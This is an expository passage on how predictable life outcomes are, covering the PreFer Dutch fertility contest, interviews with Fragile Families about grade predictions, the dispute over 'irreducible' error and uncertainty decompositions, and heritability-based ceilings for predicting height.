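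| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Error rate | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, winner | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 9% | 0.53 |
| Survey, intentions baseline | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 14% | 0.38 |
| Survey, demographic baseline | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 25% | 0.01 |
| Register, winner | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 13% | 0.35 |
| Register, demographic baseline | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 15% | 0.15 |

The same team won both phases, each time with gradient-boosted decision trees. These models add up the predictions of many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it.

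F1 can be written as twice the number of correctly predicted births, divided by the sum of predicted and actual births. Because this is not an average loss over cases, it does not split into Bayes error and excess risk, and maximising it requires a different decision rule. Predicting a birth for one more person with probability p of having a child adds 2p to the expected numerator and 1 to the denominator, which raises the score whenever 2p exceeds the current F1. A team with an F1 of 0.59 should therefore predict a birth for anyone whose probability is above about 0.3, although most people with a probability of 0.3 will not have a child.

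Several teams, including the winner of the register phase, adjusted their thresholds in this way, which helps explain two odd results in the table. The winning register model has an error rate of 13%, hardly better than the 15% from predicting that nobody will have a child. The demographic baseline for the register, which used a threshold of 0.5, has less than a third of the winner's F1 but more than two fifths of the winner's R².

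### The survey and the register compared

The scores of 0.76 and 0.59 are not directly comparable, because 22% of the people in the survey data had a child, compared with 15% in the register. The same model usually has a higher F1 when the outcome is more common. The winning register model correctly predicts 64% of births and wrongly predicts a birth for 9% of the people who did not have a child. If those two rates stayed the same, its F1 would rise to about 0.65 in a population where 22% have a child.

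The survey overstated the share of people with a new child because of dropout: a birth could be identified from one answer, but ruling one out required answers for the whole period. Sivak and colleagues used the registers to fill in missing outcomes, which increased the survey's training set to 1,688 people and lowered the share with a new child to 15%. The winning survey model, retrained on these people, had an F1 of 0.68. When they also removed births at random from the test set until the share there was 15%, the average F1 was 0.63, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.56 to 0.69. Together, these changes removed most of the survey's apparent advantage.

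Sivak and colleagues also linked the two data sources and tested both models on the same people. The mean squared error was 0.09 for the retrained survey model and 0.12 for the register model, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.01 to 0.05. Mean squared error is a risk, so the usual decomposition applies. The survey model was trained on only 1,688 people and the register model on about 4 million, so the survey model most likely did better because the survey had better features. Sivak and colleagues note that it may also have had a slight advantage because its training and test cases came from the same panel, which may underrepresent some groups.

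### A few relevant features

The most useful survey questions asked whether people expected to have more children and how soon. People who answer these questions are forecasting their own behavior, and they know things that no register contains. The intentions baseline used only these answers, yet only 38% of the submitted survey models had a higher F1. When Sivak and colleagues retrained the winning model without any variables on intentions, its F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.65. The same change lowered the F1 of a model that used all the available variables from 2017 to 2020 from 0.71 to 0.54. Thousands of other variables could not replace the missing answers, at least with so few training cases.

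Earlier research on student grades had a similar result. Bjerre-Nielsen, Kassarnig and colleagues (2021), in *Task-specific information outperforms surveillance-style big data in predictive analytics*, studied 521 students at a Danish technical university. The researchers had two years of behavioural data, including class attendance, phone use in class, time on campus and the grades of each student's contacts, as well as personality surveys and administrative records of family background and school grades. They used these data to predict whether each student's university grades would be in the bottom 20%, the middle 60% or the top 20%.

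Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of correct predictions in the three groups, and random guessing gives 33%. The behavioural data gave 43% and the administrative records gave 58%. Using both together gave no improvement over the records alone. In a separate comparison, past grades alone did 18 percentage points better than all other information combined.

The behavioural data may contain more information about grades. Each model had only about 390 training cases, which may be too few to learn the effects of weak features. But the experiment does show that a few relevant columns can predict better than many less relevant ones. When Cantrell and colleagues predicted height at age 15, their selected method explained 62% of the variance, and so did a regression on only two features, the child's sex and height percentile at age 9.

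In PreFer, the survey and register data each added useful information. Sivak and colleagues gave the survey model the register model's predicted birth probability as an extra feature, which raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68. The starting score is lower than 0.76 because they had to leave out additional training cases that the winning team had constructed from earlier years. When they restricted the register model to features that the survey also had, F1 rose only to 0.65, so the rest of the gain seems to come from information found only in the registers. All these differences are uncertain because the test set had only 395 people.

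### Flat learning curves

Sivak and colleagues retrained the two winning models on samples of different sizes. The register model had an F1 of 0.50 when its training set was as small as the survey's and 0.59 when it was trained on all 4 million people. Its F1 improved little beyond about 100,000 people, and the survey model's improved little beyond about 1,000. Sivak and colleagues conclude that larger samples alone are unlikely to bring major improvements.

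The survey's curve ends at 1,688 cases, which is too few to support much of a conclusion. Györfi proved a rate of n^(−1/6) for histograms with ten features. If the survey model learned at that rate, going from 1,000 to 1,688 cases would remove only 8% of its excess risk. A test set of 395 cases is too small to detect that change, even if most of the model's error were estimation error.

The register curve is better evidence because it continues from 100,000 to 4 million cases. This fortyfold increase would remove 46% of the excess risk at the rate for ten features, but only 7% at the rate for 100 features, which is about how many the winning model used. Real models often learn much faster than these guaranteed rates, so the curve still suggests that this model had little estimation error left. But F1 can stay flat while the predicted probabilities improve, because it changes only when a probability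 crosses the threshold.

The combined model is slight evidence against a plateau. When the register model used only features shared with the survey, adding its predictions improved the survey model if the register model had been trained on the full 4 million people, but not if it had been trained on 50,000 or 500,000. The gain, from 0.63 to 0.65, amounts to finding about two more of the 88 births in the test set, so it could easily be luck.

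Even a perfectly flat curve shows only that the model that produced it has stopped improving with more cases. In the earlier histogram example, a model with 10 bins stopped improving at about 100,000 cases, while one with 100 bins continued to improve. Sivak and colleagues retrained only the best model for each source, and they noted that other methods or richer features might benefit more from additional cases. The winning register team also chose its variables by hand, so its curve does not show how much a model could learn from the full register, which contains decades of dated events and links between people.

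### Agreement among methods

The four best register models came from quite different methods, but their F1 scores were all between 0.57 and 0.59. The five best models all missed the same 21% of births. Sivak and colleagues tried averaging the models' predictions, training a new model on those predictions, and adding features from other teams' models to the winning one. None of these improved on the winner for either data source. They infer that the algorithms were not the main constraint.

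Combining the teams' models did not improve predictions, which shows that the teams had little complementary information, but they could still all have missed the same pattern. Suppose that every team in a contest fits straight lines to the earlier example in which Y = X² and X is uniform on [−1, 1]. With enough cases, they all get nearly the same flat line. Their learning curves level off, every team has large errors on the same cases, and averaging the lines gives another straight line. This contest would produce all the evidence seen in PreFer, even though the Bayes error is zero and the entire error is approximation error.

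PreFer's teams could use boosted trees, which can approximate very complicated functions of the features they receive. The limits the teams shared are more likely to come from how they turned the raw records into features. Many teams started from the same prepared file of 108 variables, and restrictions on the secure computer system ruled out some alternatives. One team gave up on a neural network that would have learned directly from the links between people, and instead calculated averages over each person's contacts.

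The agreement also involves fewer independent methods than it appears to. One of the four best teams fine-tuned a language model on written life histories, but each history included the birth probability predicted by a boosted-tree model. The team reports that this prediction was the main source of its score and that the language model did worse without it. The histories were also limited to about 1,000 tokens. A transformer trained from scratch on about 19 million life sequences is a more independent case, and it also reached 0.57.

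Even when existing methods give similar results, a new one can give different results. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 24 billion parameters on the life histories of about 65,000 people from a German household survey. The task was to predict a person's next recorded life event, such as a marriage or a change of job, and their age when it would happen.

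| Method | Correct event | Correct event and age |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 52.9% | 8.6% |
| Transformer trained from scratch | 50.4% | 8.8% |
| Two recurrent neural networks | 56.4% and 56.5% | 11.6% and 13.8% |
| Boosted trees | 58.2% | 15.0% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 61.6% | 35.3% |

From the first five methods alone, an analyst might have concluded that the event and age together could be predicted correctly at most about 15% of the time. The language model more than doubled that rate, although it was only slightly better at predicting the event alone. Its training on a huge amount of text before the survey data may have made up for the small number of life histories. But Liu and colleagues built the competing models themselves, so some of the gap could come from weak competitors. A contest with independent teams would guard against that.

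The newer methods could also change the results on the Fragile Families data. Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods like those in the original contest and did not test language models or TabPFN, a model trained in advance on many different tables. They say that how well such methods would perform in their setting is an open question.

### A ceiling simulated from reproductive biology

The contest does not provide a lower limit on the error, so Sivak and colleagues estimated one from research on conception and pregnancy. Two couples with identical features can start trying for a child on the same day and have different results. Suppose a couple has a 5% chance each month of starting a pregnancy that leads to a birth. To have the child within 36 months, they must start the pregnancy in the first 27. The probability that they do not start one in that time is 0.95²⁷, or 25%. With a monthly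 chance of 10%, it is 6%.

The simulation has four steps:

1. Draw a large artificial population from 1,231 women in the survey, keeping each woman's age, partnership status and stated intention.
2. Let everyone who has a partner and wants a child within three years try continuously. Draw each person's fertility and age of sterility at random, then determine by chance when she conceives and whether the pregnancy leads to a birth.
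3. Give no children to anyone else, except for births from contraceptive failure, which go to randomly chosen people with partners.
4. Fit a logistic regression to some of these people, using only age, partnership and intention, and calculate its F1 on the others.

The regression uses every factor that influences births in this artificial population except chance, so its F1 estimates the highest possible score. This estimate depends on the share of births that result from contraceptive failure. About 17% of births in the Netherlands are unplanned, but some of these happen because people used no contraception, and features such as age and education might help predict those births. Sivak and colleagues therefore tried values from 1% to 17%.

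| | Survey precision | Survey recall | Survey F1 | Register F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 1% from contraceptive failure | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Simulation, 17% from contraceptive failure | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Winning models on real people | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The winning survey model matches the simulation's precision but has lower recall. It missed a third of births, compared with 2% to 17% in the simulation. Over all the rounds of the survey phase, the best recall among high-precision models rose only from 58% to 66%.

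If 22% of the simulated people had a child, as in the survey's test set, the simulated precision and recall in the table would imply error rates of roughly 2.6% and 5.5%. The winning survey model's error rate is 9%, so on these assumptions, chance in reproduction would account for between about 30% and 60% of its errors.

The simulated regression uses a threshold of 0.5, which is not the best for F1. This probably makes little difference, because the births it misses are nearly all contraceptive failures among people who had a low probability of a birth.

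The assumptions about behaviour matter more. Everyone in the simulation sticks to their intention for three years, and those who want a child start trying at once with a willing partner. On the survey's test set, though, a rule that predicted a birth for everyone who hoped for a child within three years had an F1 of only 0.62, with a precision of 66% and a recall of 58%. Some people delayed or changed their plans, some did not find a partner in time, and others had a child they were not planning in 2020. If data from 2020 cannot predict these changes, the Bayes error is well above the simulated minimum.

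The timing of the missed births suggests that information from 2020 quickly becomes less useful. The winning register model correctly predicted births in early 2021 much more often than later ones, and its success rate fell most steeply in the first months. Many of the mothers in those months were already pregnant at the end of 2020. Before the later births, people still had time to meet a partner, separate, lose a job or change their minds about having a child.

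Sivak and colleagues think their ceiling is too high for several reasons besides these assumptions about behaviour. They used relatively high estimates of fertility, and they assumed that a woman's chance of conceiving is unrelated to her risk of losing a pregnancy. If women who have trouble conceiving also tend to lose more pregnancies, births would probably be harder to predict. They also left out the influence of chance on health, work and relationships.

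The ceiling could be too low because the simulation treats differences in fertility between women of the same age as chance, although genes and environment explain some of them. Someone who could measure these causes could use them as additional features and might score above the ceiling. Sivak and colleagues acknowledge this but expect much of the necessary data, such as events inside cells during a particular month, to remain unavailable.

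Fertility clinics have more medical information than the contest provided, and they still find births hard to predict. *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (2026) reviews models that predict whether a treatment will lead to a birth. Models that passed independent checks have an AUC of about 0.73. This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen successful treatment higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, and random scores would give 0.5. The review treats reported AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98 as signs of faulty study design, partly because a third to a half of infertility and early pregnancy loss remains unexplained. But the unexplained cases may have causes that nobody has measured yet, so even the clinical results do not establish how much of the variation is chance.

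## Interviews about failed predictions, and the dispute over the word "irreducible"

A contest can measure how far the best predictions fall short without revealing which missing facts would have improved them. To look for such facts, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed families from the Fragile Families Challenge for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They focused on one of the contest's six outcomes, the child's grade point average at age 15, calculated from the child's self-reported grades in English, history, mathematics and science on a scale from 1.00 to 4.00. The best model had explained 19% of the variance in this average.

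### Choosing and interviewing the families

A team of 16 researchers held 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 families, 39 of them young people and 34 their main carers. An earlier version of the paper, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), describes how the team chose the families. They selected children in three cities from the contest's test set, so that no model had trained on these children. In each city they sorted the children into three equal groups by predicted grades. From each group they took the child whose grades were furthest above the prediction and the child whose grades were furthest below it. They then divided the rest of the group into three by prediction error and drew one child at random from each part. This gave 45 families, including 18 extreme cases. Thirty-eight of these families took part, and the team found replacements for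 two others.

Interviewers worked in pairs. One led the conversation without knowing the child's grades or the prediction error. The other knew both and asked further questions at the end. Lundberg and colleagues wanted to prevent an interviewer who knew the outcome from asking questions until something seemed to justify it. The protection was only partial, because the young people knew how they had done at school and the interview guide included a question about their grades.

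### Three kinds of missing information

Lundberg and colleagues divide the expected squared error of a predictor f into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²].

They call the first part irreducible error. It is the Bayes error for squared loss, which is the average variance of grades among children with identical features. The second part, which they call learning error, combines approximation, estimation and optimisation error. The interviews suggested three sources of irreducible error. The table gives one or two examples of each, under pseudonyms. Bella's grades come from slides by Salganik and Edin (2024), *The unpredictability of life outcomes*.

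| Missing information | Child | Predicted average | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the features were recorded | Bella | 3.06 | 1.50 |
| Events after the features were recorded | Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 |
| A feature that nobody recorded | Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 |
| A feature recorded too coarsely | Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 |

The features covered the years up to age 9, so they missed what happened in the following six. Bella's parents were married and had steady jobs. Then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella, left to cope largely alone, began to struggle at school. Charles attended an online school and usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could see him. But in the one term that counted for the survey, he worked in the basement and often played video games.

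Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities that put the family at risk. But an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning, her grandparents provided an address that let her attend a better school, and an aunt later gave her mother a steady job. The model had no measure of this support network.

The survey did ask Hennessey, at age 9, how close she felt to her mother. She chose the lowest of four answers, "not very close". In the interview she described physical fights and said that her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. A model cannot use this answer to distinguish her from children who chose it because their mothers were merely distant. Suppose that half the children who choose this answer have an average grade of 1.8 and the other half an average of 2.8. The best prediction for all of them is 2.3, and the difference between the halves adds 0.25 to the variance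 within the group. A fifth answer that separated the two halves would remove that 0.25.

Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. The facts that seemed to matter differed from family to family. One boy was mentored by a wealthy family in another state, and another had a landlord who built him a gym in the basement.

### What the interviews can and cannot establish

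The interviews are good evidence that the features lacked relevant information. No survey answer from age 9 could record a later death, and a question with four possible answers cannot capture everything about a relationship.

The interviews cannot establish how much of the total error this information would explain. If an event happens to a share p of children, regardless of their recorded features, and lowers their grades by d points, it adds p(1 − p)d² to the irreducible error. An event that happens to 2% of children and lowers their grades by a full point adds about 0.02, which is 4% of the variance in grades if their standard deviation is 0.7. On average, such an event would occur in fewer than one of 40 families, so the sample is too small to estimate how common it is. Extreme cases are also overrepresented in the sample. Lundberg and colleagues know each family's chance of selection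 and could correct for this, but the estimates would still be very imprecise.

A single error may also combine both kinds. Bella's grades were 1.56 points below the prediction. If the average among children with identical features were 2.60, then 0.46 points of the gap would be learning error and 1.10 would be due to facts the features left out. Nobody can check this split, because no other child is likely to have the same values on all 12,942 features.

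Hindsight is also a problem, because if Lola's grades had been poor, her mother's illegal activities would have seemed an equally convincing explanation. The interviews with children whose grades were close to the prediction might show how often similar troubles had no visible effect, but Lundberg and colleagues do not report such a comparison. A proper test would record these facts for many children in advance and check whether they improve predictions for other children. Lundberg and colleagues likewise say the strongest evidence will come from contests or from predictions that researchers register before the outcomes occur.

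### Too many combinations, too few families

Lundberg and colleagues give a reason to expect a large learning error, though they do not estimate it. If each of the 12,942 features had only two values, there would be 2^12,942 possible combinations, a number with nearly 3,900 digits. The training set had 2,121 families, about one for each of the 2,048 combinations of just eleven such features.

Experts could narrow the search to 1,000 features, but even a linear model with those features and the product of every pair would have 500,500 coefficients, or 236 per family. Lundberg and colleagues see no evidence that anyone knows enough about human lives to shorten the list much further.

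The number of combinations does not by itself prove that learning error is large. If the effects of the features simply add up, a model needs only one coefficient per feature, and far fewer if most features are irrelevant. The later study by Cantrell and colleagues provides more direct evidence, because the selected method often did worse than a regression on a single feature. A model can also use knowledge from outside the survey without an expert choosing the features, as with the language model that Liu and colleagues adapted to German life histories.

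Lundberg and colleagues set out what three kinds of additional data would do:

| Addition | Irreducible error | Learning error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| More cases | unchanged | falls | falls |
| More features | falls | may rise | may fall or rise |
| More cases and more features | may fall | may rise if the new cases are too few for the new features | may fall or rise |

In the first row, learning error falls no further than the approximation error.

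Lundberg and colleagues expect low accuracy to be normal when researchers predict life outcomes from long-term surveys, though they call this speculation because they studied only one outcome. They name two likely exceptions: outcomes that an earlier value of the same outcome predicts well, and predictions over a very short period, such as a day. Height at age 15 is an example of the first, since Cantrell and colleagues could predict it fairly well from sex and height at age 9.

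### The objection to "irreducible"

Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object that errors are irreducible only relative to the available information. Grades at 15 may be hard to predict from current surveys but easy to predict from future data. Yan and Rahal worry that readers who miss this will conclude that better predictions can never help prevent bad outcomes.

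They propose a different division of the error. It compares the current prediction with one from a perfect model that has a perfectly chosen and measured set of features. A made-up student whose actual average is 1.5 illustrates the steps:

| Step | Prediction | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Current model and data | 2.7 | |
| With perfect features | 2.0 | −0.7 |
| With accurate outcomes in the training data as well | 1.9 | −0.1 |
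| With the true function from features to outcome | 1.7 | −0.2 |
| Actual outcome | 1.5 | −0.2 |

The first two changes are due to measurement error, which here includes features that nobody recorded. The third is due to what Yan and Rahal call model approximation error. Unlike approximation error in the usual sense, it also includes the effects of a limited sample and imperfect training. They call all three epistemic, because better knowledge could remove them. The last is due to chance, or aleatoric error, which no research could remove.

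One can relate the two accounts exactly. Let Z be the perfect set of features, and suppose that it contains the recorded features X. Then

E[Var(Y | X)] = E[Var(Y | Z)] + E[Var(E[Y | Z] | X)].

The left side is irreducible error in Lundberg and colleagues' sense. The first term on the right is chance error in Yan and Rahal's sense, and the second is error that better features would remove. In the XOR example with A and B as features, the left side is 0.09. If Z also contains the hidden bit C, the chance error is 0, so the missing feature accounts for all of the 0.09.

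Yan and Rahal's division leaves out one source of measured error. Their term for errors in measuring the outcome covers only the harm those errors do during training. The contest also scored predictions against self-reported grades, so random mistakes in the reports would add error to even a perfect forecast of the true grades. Lundberg and colleagues' irreducible error includes these mistakes, because their outcome is the reported grade.

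In an announcement from Oxford's Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science, Yan and Rahal also argue, with good reason, that in open, changing systems nobody can know whether predictions can be improved unless they are already perfect. Even with fixed features, no estimator of the Bayes error has a guaranteed rate of convergence, and there is no sample at all for features that nobody has yet thought of measuring. Simulated ceilings, like the one for Dutch births, depend on assumptions about which influences will remain unmeasured.

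But their claim that researchers can call an outcome predictable only after removing all epistemic error goes too far. The winning survey model for Dutch births had an R² of 0.53, so, apart from sampling error, at least about half of the variance is predictable for people like those in the survey. An R² of 0.19 for grades likewise shows that grades are at least somewhat predictable, but it doesn't rule out much better predictions.

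### The reply from the definition of the task

Lundberg and colleagues answer much of the objection with their definition of a prediction task, which consists of its features, its outcome and the process that produces the training sample. Irreducible error is fixed for a given task, and they say only changing the task can reduce it. Adding questions about Lola's neighbour and grandparents would create a new task with its own, probably lower, irreducible error. Future technology cannot change the irreducible error of the old task, though nobody knows its value.

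On this reading, the two sides hardly disagree about the facts. Yan and Rahal accept that the grades are difficult to predict in this task from currently measurable information. Their warning applies to readers who drop that qualification and to general statements about how predictable lives are. For example, the definition cannot support Lundberg and colleagues' expectation of low accuracy in other surveys, because those surveys have different features.

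The word "irreducible" also covers errors that differ in how easily a new task would remove them. The survey's designers could have asked about Lola's helpers, or offered Hennessey more answers, without changing the age at which the prediction is made. For Bella, they would have needed a later survey or some early sign of her father's death. For Charles, predicting a different outcome might have been enough, because his grades recovered after that one term and an average over several years would have been closer to the prediction. Yan and Rahal similarly distinguish whether someone will have a child from when they will have one, since the two questions have different amounts of chance error.

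### Is the aleatoric–epistemic distinction well defined?

Yan and Rahal rely on the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, which has itself come under criticism. In machine learning, the most common way to separate the two is a formula for the entropy of a prediction:

H(Y) = E[H(Y | θ)] + I(Y; θ).

Here θ is the model's unknown parameters, and the averages are taken over the forecaster's current beliefs about them. Many researchers call the first term on the right aleatoric uncertainty and the second, the mutual information, epistemic uncertainty.

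Suppose a forecaster has never seen a certain coin tossed and considers every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. The total uncertainty about the next toss is 1 bit, which the formula divides into 0.72 bits of aleatoric and 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. After many tosses, however, the remaining uncertainty will be 1 bit if the coin is fair and almost zero if it has two heads. The 0.72 figure is right on average over the forecaster's beliefs but wrong for both of these coins. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats the two terms as estimates of how much uncertainty unlimited data would leave and how much it would remove, and shows that these estimates can be far off when there are few observations.

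They also argue that two words, "aleatoric" and "epistemic", are too few, because researchers use them for a model's uncertainty, the amount by which more data would reduce it, the accuracy of the model's predictions, and the spread of the data. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to represent uncertainty, notes that epistemic uncertainty often means "everything else". It cites an experiment in which aleatoric measures were better than epistemic ones at recognising inputs unlike the training data, a task that should favour epistemic measures.

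Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the part that more training data removes, but Young proves that the usual formula for it can contradict this definition. In the earlier example with training cases only at X = 0, all the uncertainty about the unknown bit at X = 1 counts as epistemic under the formula, yet more cases at X = 0 never reduce it. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more cases from the same source can reduce and a part that only a different source can reduce.

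Engineers often train several networks from different random starting points and treat their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. This measure fails on the same kind of problem. Young trained eight networks on a version of the example in which the outcome at X = 1 matches the unknown bit 90% of the time. The correct epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats throughout training, but the networks' disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.0004 nats because all eight learned to give both outcomes a probability of about one half. Agreement between models is therefore poor evidence that no useful information is missing.

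The choice of model class can also blur the distinction. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, generated two classes with a curved boundary and known probabilities, then fitted neural networks of different widths to 20,000 cases. Networks with one or two hidden nodes were more uncertain than the true probabilities justified. More data would not remove this excess, so an analyst might well call it aleatoric, but wider networks did not have it. Similarly, in the XOR example, a logistic regression on A and B converges to a probability of one half in all four cells, which is 1 bit of uncertainty instead of the true 0.469 bits. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a richer model can explain what a simpler one treats as noise.

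Alamri and colleagues also found that more data can make a model less certain. A flexible network fitted to few cases was overconfident, and adding cases raised its uncertainty while bringing its probabilities closer to the true ones. A change in a model's stated uncertainty therefore does not measure how much error the data removed.

Some critics conclude that the boundary is a matter of choice. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) describes it as a decision about where to stop refining a model, and adds a third kind of uncertainty, about whether the analyst has defined the right quantity. For example, Charles's grades from one bad term may be the wrong measure of how he was doing at school.

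Others defend the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. According to Alamri and colleagues, Sale and colleagues argue in a 2026 paper that the distinction is meaningful once the analyst has stated what may change, such as the number of cases, the features or the model class. The same uncertainty can then be aleatoric in one setting and epistemic in another. Alamri and colleagues agree, but want researchers who call an uncertainty reducible to name the resource that would reduce it. Bickford Smith and colleagues ask researchers to state the loss function, the learning method and the way of gathering new data.

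This defence supports Lundberg and colleagues' use of "irreducible", which is relative to a stated task. It helps Yan and Rahal less, because their chance error is meant to be the error that remains at the limit of human progress. They open their article with Laplace's idea that a mind that knew the complete present state of the universe could calculate the whole future. If Laplace was right and the perfect set of features could include that state, chance error would be zero for every outcome. Yet they also say that chance error is larger for a vote three elections away than for the next one, which makes sense only if some facts are unavailable to the forecaster. They do not specify which facts, so their term needs the same qualification they want added to "irreducible".

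## Heredity and weather: limits estimated without the predictive model

Geneticists and meteorologists can estimate how predictable an outcome is without building a good predictor. Geneticists compare people who share more or less of their DNA, and meteorologists measure how fast small errors grow in a simulated atmosphere. The simulated ceiling for Dutch births works in a similar way, but there is far more evidence to check the ceilings for height and weather against.

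### How heritability limits a genetic score

Heritability is the share of the variance in a trait, such as height, that genetic differences account for in a particular population. If the features are a person's complete DNA, the Bayes error for squared loss is the average variance in the trait among people with the same DNA. A predictor that uses only DNA therefore cannot have an R² above the heritability, unless the DNA also contains information about the person's environment.

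Most published estimates are of narrow-sense heritability, which is the share of variation in a trait that one could predict by giving each genetic variant a fixed effect and adding up the effects. A variant is a place in the DNA where people differ. Genetic scores normally add up effects in the same way, so the narrow-sense heritability for a set of variants limits how well such scores can predict from those variants. A predictor that also used combinations of variants might exceed this limit.

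The heritability of height, h², can be estimated without knowing the effect of any single genetic variant. If genetic effects add up and relatives' environments are unrelated, the heights of two people with relatedness π have a correlation of πh². Siblings have a relatedness of about ½, so a correlation of 0.4 between their heights would imply that h² is about 0.8.

Real families violate these assumptions. Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022), in *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, found that the height of one parent or sibling explains 25% to 30% of the variance in a person's height. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.50 to 0.55. Doubling it gives a heritability of 1.0 to 1.1, but heritability cannot exceed 1. One reason the estimate is so high is that tall people tend to have children with other tall people, so relatives share more of the variants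 that affect height than the formula assumes. Another is that relatives grow up in similar environments.

Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, corrected for these mating patterns and estimated the heritability of height at 0.88 from 171,446 pairs of relatives. They also estimated it from the whole genomes of 347,630 people who were not closely related. Pairs of strangers differ slightly in how much DNA they share, and the sample's roughly 60 billion pairs are enough to detect whether those who share slightly more also have slightly more similar heights. With 40 million variants, this estimate was 0.71. A simpler calculation on the same people gave 0.86 before correcting for mating patterns and 0.70 after, so a ceiling of this kind can depend heavily on its assumptions.

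### Height scores and their ceilings

The first genetic scores for height were far below any of these ceilings. According to *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data*, the first three large studies, with more than 50,000 samples in total, found 54 locations in the genome that together explained about 5% of the variance. *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face* reports that a 2010 study of over 180,000 people found 180 locations that explained about 10%.

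Yengo and colleagues combined data from 5.4 million people. In people of European ancestry, a score based on 12,111 variants explained 40% of the variance in height, and a score that used all of the roughly 1.1 million variants in a standard panel explained 44.7%. The table compares the better score with three ceilings. The last column assumes that heights have a standard deviation of 7 cm before any prediction.

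| Height, European ancestry | Share of variance | Standard deviation of remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| Best score in 2022 | 45% | 5.2 cm |
| Ceiling for the common variants in the panel | about 50% | 4.9 cm |
| Ceiling for 40 million variants from whole genomes | 71% | 3.8 cm |
| Ceiling estimated from relatives | 88% | 2.4 cm |

Subtracting each row from the next gives only a rough breakdown of the remaining error, because the estimates come from different samples and methods.

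The first gap, about 5 percentage points, is mostly estimation error. The score has the right features, but even data from millions of people is not enough to measure every small effect precisely.

The second gap, about 21 points, comes from missing features, because the panel leaves out rare variants and some common ones.

The third gap, about 17 points, is harder to explain. Wainschtein and colleagues mention extremely rare variants, long rearrangements of DNA that their sequencing method detects poorly, and interactions between variants. Rearrangements seem unlikely to account for much of the gap. *Structural variants contribute substantially to complex trait heritability* reports that including them raised heritability estimates by a median of about 3% across 31 traits. Part of the gap may not be genetic. *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, a commentary, argues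 that estimates from relatives include an unknown amount of environmental influence, which would make the 88% ceiling too high.

The last 12 points, from 88% to 100%, are due to environmental differences, chance and noise in the height measurements. DNA cannot predict these, but other features might. Yengo and colleagues found that the average height of a person's parents explained about 44% of the variance, and that combining it with the genetic score explained about 55%. The combined figure is above the 50% ceiling for the panel's variants because the parents' heights also reflect unmeasured variants and the family's environment.

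### Approximation error in additive scores

The breakdown has no separate entry for approximation error because the ceilings for the panel and for whole genomes are based on the assumption that the variants' effects are additive. If the effects are not additive, a more flexible predictor could exceed these ceilings with the same variants.

An additive score based on A and B explains none of the variance in the XOR example, but that is an extreme case because each bit equals 1 in half of people. Suppose each equals 1 in only 10% of people and nothing else affects the outcome. Someone with A = 1 then usually has B = 0, so A alone is a good predictor of the XOR, and an additive score explains 78% of the variance. Additive scores can therefore do well even when variants interact.

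Direct tests have given mixed results. *Performance of deep-learning-based approaches to improve polygenic scores* compares neural networks with linear regression on 28 traits. The networks detected small non-linear effects but predicted less accurately. *Modeling gene interactions in polygenic prediction via geometric deep learning* reports that a network designed around gene interactions explained 8.5% more of the variance in height than the methods it was compared with. For a score that explains 40% of the variance, that relative gain would be about 3 percentage points.

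Neither result measures approximation error on its own. A neural network's larger estimation error may mask its lower approximation error. An apparent interaction can also result from a missing feature. If an unmeasured variant occurs mainly in people who carry two particular measured variants, a network will detect an interaction between the measured ones, even if the effects of all three are additive.

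### More people, and people from elsewhere

The learning curve for height has flattened. Yengo and colleagues found that increasing the sample from 2.5 million to 4 million people of European ancestry raised the number of identified variants from 7,020 to 9,863 but the score's R² by less than 2.7 percentage points. The whole-genome estimate indicates that the plateau, at about 45% of the variance in height, is a limit of the panel rather than of DNA. The learning curve alone cannot distinguish between the two.

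Researchers could not tell from the ceiling alone how quickly they would approach it. They had predicted that just over 3 million people would be enough to find 6,000 to 7,000 variants accounting for more than 90% of the panel's ceiling. It actually took about 10,000 variants to account for 80% to 90% of the ceiling. Yengo and colleagues think the main reason is that the prediction was based on the wrong distribution of effect sizes. If other traits need proportionally more data, a similar result for body mass index would take about 50 million people.

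The scores are also much less accurate outside the population that supplied most of the data. Three quarters of the participants had European ancestry, and the scores based on the whole panel explained only 14% to 24% of the variance in other groups. Many variants in the panel predict height only because they tend to be inherited together with variants that affect it, and these associations differ between populations. Yengo and colleagues estimate that such differences, along with differences in how common the variants are, explain up to 84% of the loss of accuracy in people of African ancestry relative to people of European ancestry. Adding 1.5 million people of European ancestry improved accuracy by less than 1.3 percentage points in people of East Asian or African ancestry, whereas adding about 1 million people of other ancestries improved the accuracy of the multi-ancestry score by more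 than 3.4 points.

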